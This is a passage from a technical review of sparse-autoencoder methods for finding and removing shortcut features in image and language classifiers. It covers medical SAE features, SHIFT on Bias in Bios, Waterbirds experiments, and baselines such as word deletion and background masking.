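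Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) present the largest collection of medical SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They trained SAEs for two backbones, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using 909,873 slices of 1,844 CT and MRI scans from ten institutions. MedGemma, a language model for medical images, then described each backbone's 100 clearest features. It based each description on a few images that strongly activated the feature and on information about the scans.

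A second run of MedGemma checked the descriptions by ranking five candidates for the same images. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with an expected 20 from random guessing. The features represent body region, imaging plane, scanner type (CT or MRI) and patient characteristics.

Wesp and colleagues also report that ten features recover 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance at recognising anatomy. That figure is the ratio of two AUROCs, about 0.80 and 0.91, but guessing already gives 0.5. Counting only the part above 0.5, the ten features keep about 73%. A control with an untrained version of the network reached 0.61 to 0.65, or about 70% recovery by the original ratio. The trained features are clearly better than that, but by less than the 87.8% figure suggests.

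A feature that separates CT from MRI would be an obvious shortcut if most of the sick patients in a dataset had one kind of scan and most of the healthy ones had the other. Wesp and colleagues couldn't test this because their scans show normal anatomy, so there is no disease to predict. MedGemma had information about each scan's type, orientation, anatomy and patient, but not the hospital, so a feature that tracked one hospital's practices would probably have been named for something else.

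The medical cues therefore have very different levels of support:

| Cue | How researchers identified its features | Test of whether the classifier uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Red tones in skin images | Attribution and top images | Recoloured images and a retrained classifier |
| Coloured bandages | Correlation with bandage labels | Features set to zero |
| Chest drains | Descriptions by a language model | Classifier retrained to ignore the drain |
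| ECG leads, printed text, image borders | Descriptions by a language model | Only together with the drain |
| CT or MRI, imaging plane, patient characteristics | Descriptions by a language model | None |

Features for a hospital, a scanner model or the stain on a tissue slide are harder to recognise than any of these, because they may not correspond to a visible object. They are also easy to confuse with the disease. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 slides, and 80% of A's slides and 20% of B's contain a tumour. A feature that responds only to A's scanner is active on 80% of the tumour slides and 20% of the others. A feature that responds only to tumours is active on 80% of A's slides and 20% of B's. Someone comparing the classes could therefore mistake the scanner feature for a tumour feature, and someone comparing the hospitals could make the opposite mistake.

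As with the water and bird features, the solution is to compare within each class, here the two hospitals' tumour slides with each other and their healthy slides with each other. One could then remove the scanner feature and measure accuracy for each combination of hospital and diagnosis.

Hospitals differ in many ways besides their scanners, including in their patients. For pathology, the cleanest test is to digitise the same slides on two scanners, so that only the scanner changes. For MRI, a few volunteers could have the same scan on two machines. This would be hard to justify for mammography, because it would expose people to radiation a second time just to test a classifier.

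## Whether the SHIFT result from language models carries over to images

Comparing within each class works only if every class contains images with and without the cue. If all the tumour slides came from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B, the labels would match the scanner as well as the disease. SHIFT (Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) is a method for this situation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used it on a language model with perfectly confounded training labels and raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 89.0%, without any labels that separate the shortcut from the task. The idea came from earlier work on interpreting and removing attention heads in CLIP, an image-text model.

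### SHIFT step by step

The task comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could fit the labels perfectly using gender alone. The test data contain equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

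The classifier got the profession right for 61.9% of the test biographies. If we read "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man", it got the gender right for 87.4%. Let $a$ be its average accuracy on the two groups it saw in training, and $b$ its average accuracy on male nurses and female professors. For those two groups, a wrong profession is a correct gender, so

$$\text{profession accuracy}=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad \text{gender accuracy}=\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}.$$

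This gives $a\approx 99\%$ and $b\approx 24.5\%$, so the classifier was almost always right on the familiar groups and wrong about three quarters of the time on the others.

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the features that the classifier uses. The researchers had SAEs at 16 places in the model: one for the word embeddings and three in each of five layers. For each feature, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if the feature were zero. This left 67 features with a large effect.
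2. Inspect each feature by hand. They looked at the passages from a general text collection that activate it most, and at the words whose probability changes most without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. One of these, for example, promotes words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same confounded biographies.

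The fourth step may look pointless, since those biographies taught the classifier the shortcut in the first place. Here is an invented example of why it can help. Suppose each biography contains evidence about the profession with strength 1 and evidence about gender with strength 2. The smallest weights that separate the training data with a margin of 1 are 0.2 for profession and 0.4 for gender. Then we remove three quarters of the gender evidence:

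| | Weight on profession | Weight on gender | Score for a male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.6 |
| Gender evidence cut to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Retrained | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.6 |

A positive score means "nurse". Removing gender features alone leaves the score near zero, because the classifier still has the weights it learned when gender was the easier cue. Retraining fixes this as long as the remaining gender evidence is weaker than the evidence about the profession. If it is stronger, the retrained classifier misclassifies male nurses again.

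### How much of the possible gain SHIFT achieves

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a test of SAE quality, with a score that compares the gain from removing features with the gain from training on balanced data:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{removed}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{before}}}.$$

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that removal works as well as balanced training. They apply it to overall accuracy, where SHIFT scores $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)\approx 0.86$, or 1.00 after retraining. Worst-group accuracy is a stricter measure, and the last column uses it:

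| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 0.76 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 0.96 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 0.64 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 0.57 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 0.25 |
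| Balanced training | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 1 |

Concept bottleneck probing gives the classifier only the similarities between the text's activation and a set of concept vectors. SHIFT did better than this method, and better than selecting features using gender labels from the balanced data. Marks and colleagues wanted to repeat SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even neurons chosen using labels did much worse than SHIFT.

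### Deleting the gendered words

The biographies reveal gender mainly through a few words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". If we delete pronouns and gendered titles and train a linear classifier on an early layer of the same model, accuracy is 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group. That is as good as SHIFT with retraining, and it doesn't require training an SAE or inspecting features.

The two results come from different layers, though. In layer 4, whose activations SHIFT's classifier uses, word deletion reaches 86.5% overall, slightly less than SHIFT without retraining. But the task hardly needs a language model, since a classifier trained only on another model's word embeddings reaches 92.7% after the same deletion.

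SHIFT may itself be an indirect way of deleting words. Ten of its 55 features come from the embedding SAE, which is applied to each word before the model has combined it with its neighbours. Removing only these ten gives a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 76.0% from removing all 55, while removing only the other 45 gives 58.5%. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern in overall accuracy, which rose from 59% to 86% with the embedding SAE alone, 84% with the other SAEs and 88% with all of them.

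One of SHIFT's developers has publicly accepted the objection that a simpler method, word deletion, can match SHIFT on this task. The developer also warns against defending SHIFT on the grounds that it would still work on harder tasks where word deletion would fail. If SHIFT succeeds here only because it amounts to word deletion, it could fail on those tasks too. The results without the embedding features are weak evidence that SHIFT does more than delete words.

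The reply still makes two arguments for SHIFT. The first is that inspecting features might reveal a shortcut people haven't noticed, whereas deleting words requires them to know the shortcut in advance. The second is that few other methods can remove a shortcut without data that separate it from the task. People disagree about how often this second advantage matters, since they can usually collect such data with enough effort. It plausibly matters for medical archives, where the images for different classes sometimes come from different hospitals.

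### Later tests on language models

Karvonen and colleagues used a language model as the judge in their version of SHIFT and added a second task, Amazon reviews, where the two labels are product category and sentiment. This task should be a better test because sentiment depends less on a fixed list of words than gender does. But they used it to compare SAEs with each other, not with word deletion.

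*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports 88.5% worst-group accuracy on Bias in Bios with SAEs specialised for rare concepts, compared with 76.0% for a general SAE. However, the features were chosen using labels from the balanced data. The result shows that a better SAE can help, but not that a person could have picked the right features without those labels.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tried SHIFT on two larger models. These are the worst-group accuracies, with the normalised scores in brackets:

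| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 43.7% (0.45) | 67.9% (0.66) |
| SHIFT, retrained | 92.4% (1.01) | 90.3% (1.00) |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 86.8% (0.94) | 91.5% (1.01) |
| Sparse linear probing | 87.5% (0.95) | 91.0% (1.01) |
| Balanced training | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Retraining matters much more on Gemma-2-2B than on Pythia-70M. Removing the features brought gender accuracy down to 51.6%, close to guessing, but profession accuracy was only 72.8%. By the formula above, accuracy was about 74% on the familiar groups and 71% on the others. So the classifier had stopped using gender but was mediocre on both kinds of biography. This would happen if it predicted one of the two professions far too often, and retraining can correct that even with confounded data.

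After retraining, SHIFT does as well as balanced training on both models. The two simpler methods come within about six points of SHIFT on the smaller model and do slightly better than SHIFT on the larger one. Sparse linear probing also uses SAE features, but fits a classifier to a small number of them. Yin and colleagues didn't include word deletion in the comparison.

A classifier also may not learn the shortcut from perfectly confounded labels. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a classifier on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, with 86% accuracy for profession and 64% for gender. They therefore reversed the test and removed profession features, which raised gender accuracy to 83%. Yin and colleagues found more reliance on gender on the same model. Training settings such as batch size can cause this difference.

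The intended feature and the shortcut can also be swapped in image tasks. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes networks trained to recognise the background in Waterbirds, with the bird as the shortcut. These networks relied on the bird and did poorly when the bird and background did not match.

### Which conditions hold in the image studies

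The SHIFT experiment combined several conditions that rarely occur together in work on images. The most important is that it used no labels that separate the shortcut from the task. Joseph et al. and Ahsan et al. both used such labels to choose features. Fel et al. found their directions in chest X-rays without drain labels, but used the labels to balance the images and to choose the settings by worst-group accuracy.

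Zero-shot CLIP doesn't test this condition. It has no training labels for the task, so there is no confounded classifier to correct and no data for SHIFT's fourth step. The normalised score doesn't apply directly either, because the zero-shot classifier isn't trained on balanced data. The gains on zero-shot CLIP in the earlier sections are evidence that removing features can help, but not that it helps in SHIFT's setting.

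The second condition is that someone judges the features by what they represent. Dreyer and colleagues did this for red tones in skin images, and Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the features. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a similar procedure without an SAE. It takes 4,096 directions from the weights of CLIP's last four layers and describes each one with five concepts. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the concepts relate to background or location, and the procedure removes every direction rated 3 or higher. This requires no background labels, but someone has to suspect beforehand that the model relies on the background.

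SHIFT also used SAEs throughout the model, while image studies usually edit one layer. This difference may not matter much, because Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% overall accuracy on Bias in Bios with a single top-k SAE in layer 4, slightly higher than with the 16 original SAEs.

In images, though, the choice of layer can matter a lot. Joseph and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA by as much as 8.9 points using CLIP's tenth layer, but by only 2.2 points using the eleventh.

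Later layers can also restore a cue that an edit seemed to remove. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, which makes the average activation the same for both backgrounds, to the ninth block of DINOv2 during training. A linear classifier could then barely detect the background in that block, but a nonlinear one still detected it with an AUROC above 0.98. Within two layers, linear classifiers could detect it again. They didn't try this with SAE features, but the result is a reason to measure the cue in the final layer after editing an earlier one.

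A few features carried most of the gender information in Pythia-70M. Information about a bandage or a written word might be concentrated in almost as few, although Joseph and colleagues removed 495 features for written text. Information about backgrounds is probably spread over many more. The best SAEs for SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B had between 20 and 100 active features per token, while SAEs for CLIP patches often have several hundred.

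This is how the main studies compare:

| Study | Perfectly confounded training labels | No separating labels used | Features judged by meaning | SAEs at several layers | Cue in few features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, gender | Yes | Yes | Yes, by hand | Yes | Yes |
| Fel and colleagues, chest drains | Yes | No | Yes, by a language model | No | 24 or 38 features |
| Dreyer and colleagues, red tones | No | Yes | Yes, by hand | No | Two features |
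| Ahsan and colleagues, backgrounds and bandages | No | No | No | No | 1% of the dictionary |
| Joseph and colleagues, backgrounds and hair | No training labels | No | No | One layer at a time | Unclear |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues, backgrounds and gender | No training labels | Yes | No | No | Probably not for backgrounds |

### Perfectly confounded Waterbirds

Waterbirds is easy to turn into a test like Bias in Bios. *Last Layer Re-Training* does this by discarding the training images where bird and background don't match, about 240 of the 4,795.

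In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) ran the image experiment closest to SHIFT on a dataset of this kind. They trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings of three million captioned web images. From a list of 20,000 common English words, they named each feature after the word whose CLIP embedding was closest to the feature's direction. They then trained a linear classifier on the feature activations, limiting it to five features per class.

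The classifier reads the features instead of the original embedding, so it can't use anything in the reconstruction error. This removes one of the problems with zeroing features. Judging all the features is also much easier than in SHIFT, because there are at most ten to review.

Rao and colleagues compared the full classifier with one that keeps only the bird-related features and one that keeps only the others:

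| Group | All features | Only bird features | No bird features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Overall | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

The worst group gained 13.8 points, and the two groups from the training data lost less than two points each. Without the bird features (last column), the classifier does well only when the background matches, so sorting the features by name seems to have worked.

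The gain is still much smaller than SHIFT's, partly because this classifier relied less on the shortcut to begin with. Rao and colleagues don't report balanced training, so we can't compute the normalised score. To equal SHIFT's 0.76 without retraining, balanced training would have to reach no more than

$$57.5+\frac{13.8}{0.76}\approx 75.7\%$$

on waterbirds on land. That would be low for Waterbirds. Darbinyan and colleagues measured 82.9% on the worst group with balanced data and an ordinary ResNet-50, although a classifier with only ten features might do worse.

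They also didn't retrain the classifier after removing the features. The results on Gemma suggest that retraining could help a lot, and it would need no new labels. But some of the remaining bird features may also respond to the background. For example, a feature named for a seabird may be partly active on pictures of the open sea, and retraining on perfectly confounded data wouldn't penalize the classifier for using it.

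Fel and colleagues got a much larger gain, but without an SAE. They built their own perfectly confounded training set with 2,066 birds and trained all of DINOv2 on it. Ordinary training reached 51.6% on the worst group. Adding penalties for using the background direction, like those in their chest X-ray study, brought this to between 93% and 97.7%. Even if balanced training were perfect, the normalised score would be

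$$\frac{93-51.6}{100-51.6}\approx 0.86$$

for the lowest of these results and 0.95 for the highest.

The direction is the average embedding on water minus the average embedding on land, computed from 64 birds that were each pasted onto both backgrounds (128 images). The bird is the same in both images of a pair, so the difference isolates the background. The calculation needs no bird labels, but SHIFT is meant to work without this kind of paired data. Anyone who can make such pairs could also label the birds and add the images to the training set.

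The experiment shows that the right direction is enough to correct a perfectly confounded image classifier. An SAE would have to supply a direction of similar quality. With DINOv2 frozen, using the difference between averages as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using the weights of a classifier trained to detect the background gave about 80%. Fel and colleagues conclude that an SAE user should penalise the direction $n_j$ that writes a feature into the activation rather than the weights that detect it.

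When the whole network could change and the penalty always used the original direction, DINOv2 learned to represent the background along a new one. The researchers therefore recalculated the direction from the same pairs every 100 training steps. An SAE trained before fine-tuning could become outdated in the same way, so SHIFT's retraining step is safer with a frozen backbone.

### Masking the background

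The image counterpart of word deletion is to mask the background or crop it away. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) includes this comparison for classifiers on CLIP embeddings of standard Waterbirds, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Images and training | CLIP ViT | CLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 72.3% | 61.4% |
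| Original images, last-layer retraining | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Background removed | 91.1% | 87.2% |

No SAE result on Waterbirds in the studies above reaches 91.1%. Rao and colleagues got 71.3% with perfectly confounded data, Yalavarthi and colleagues got about 69% with zero-shot CLIP, and Ahsan and colleagues got 83.6% with a fine-tuned ResNet-50. The training data, backbones and test images differ, so we can't tell from these numbers which method is better. None of these studies reports a masked-background baseline for its own classifier, so there is no evidence yet that an SAE beats masking. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that segmentation, which separates the bird from its surroundings, could also solve their Waterbirds task.

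Masking can work less well if the classifier has never seen masked images. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) left the classifier unchanged and masked the test images, keeping only the regions the model had selected as relevant. On 1,000 images, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, but accuracy fell by about nine points on each of the two groups with matching backgrounds. Average accuracy hardly changed. The bird features of Rao and colleagues did far less harm to those two groups, which is a point in favour of editing features when retraining isn't possible.

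Retraining on altered images avoids the problem. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that cuts out each bird, fills the hole in the background with a generative model, and pastes the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. It uses two masks per image to limit how much background stays attached to the bird and how much of the bird stays in the background. This creates the missing combinations of bird and background even when the original data are perfectly confounded.

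The masks don't require manual work either. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses automatic segmentation for Waterbirds and treats a region as background if it covers at least six of eight points around the edge of the image. This rule needs no labels, but it would fail for a close-up that fills the frame.

Training the backbone itself to ignore backgrounds can make it worse at other tasks. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trained CLIP's image encoder this way, using images of birds pasted onto many scenes. Zero-shot classification of birds improved, but the encoder became very poor at recognising scenes and other objects. Masking the input or removing features for one classifier leaves the backbone unchanged for other tasks.

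Like word deletion, masking works only if someone already suspects the right cue. It also works best when the cue and the object are in different places. Masking the redness within a skin lesion would also cover part of the lesion. A chest drain is a separate object, but it often crosses the lung, and covering it with a grey strip would leave a drain-shaped mark that a classifier could use just as easily. Researchers would have to paint in plausible lung tissue instead, without adding or hiding signs of a collapsed lung. X-rays with drains would therefore be a better test of SHIFT on images than Waterbirds, and painting out the drains would be the baseline for SHIFT to beat.
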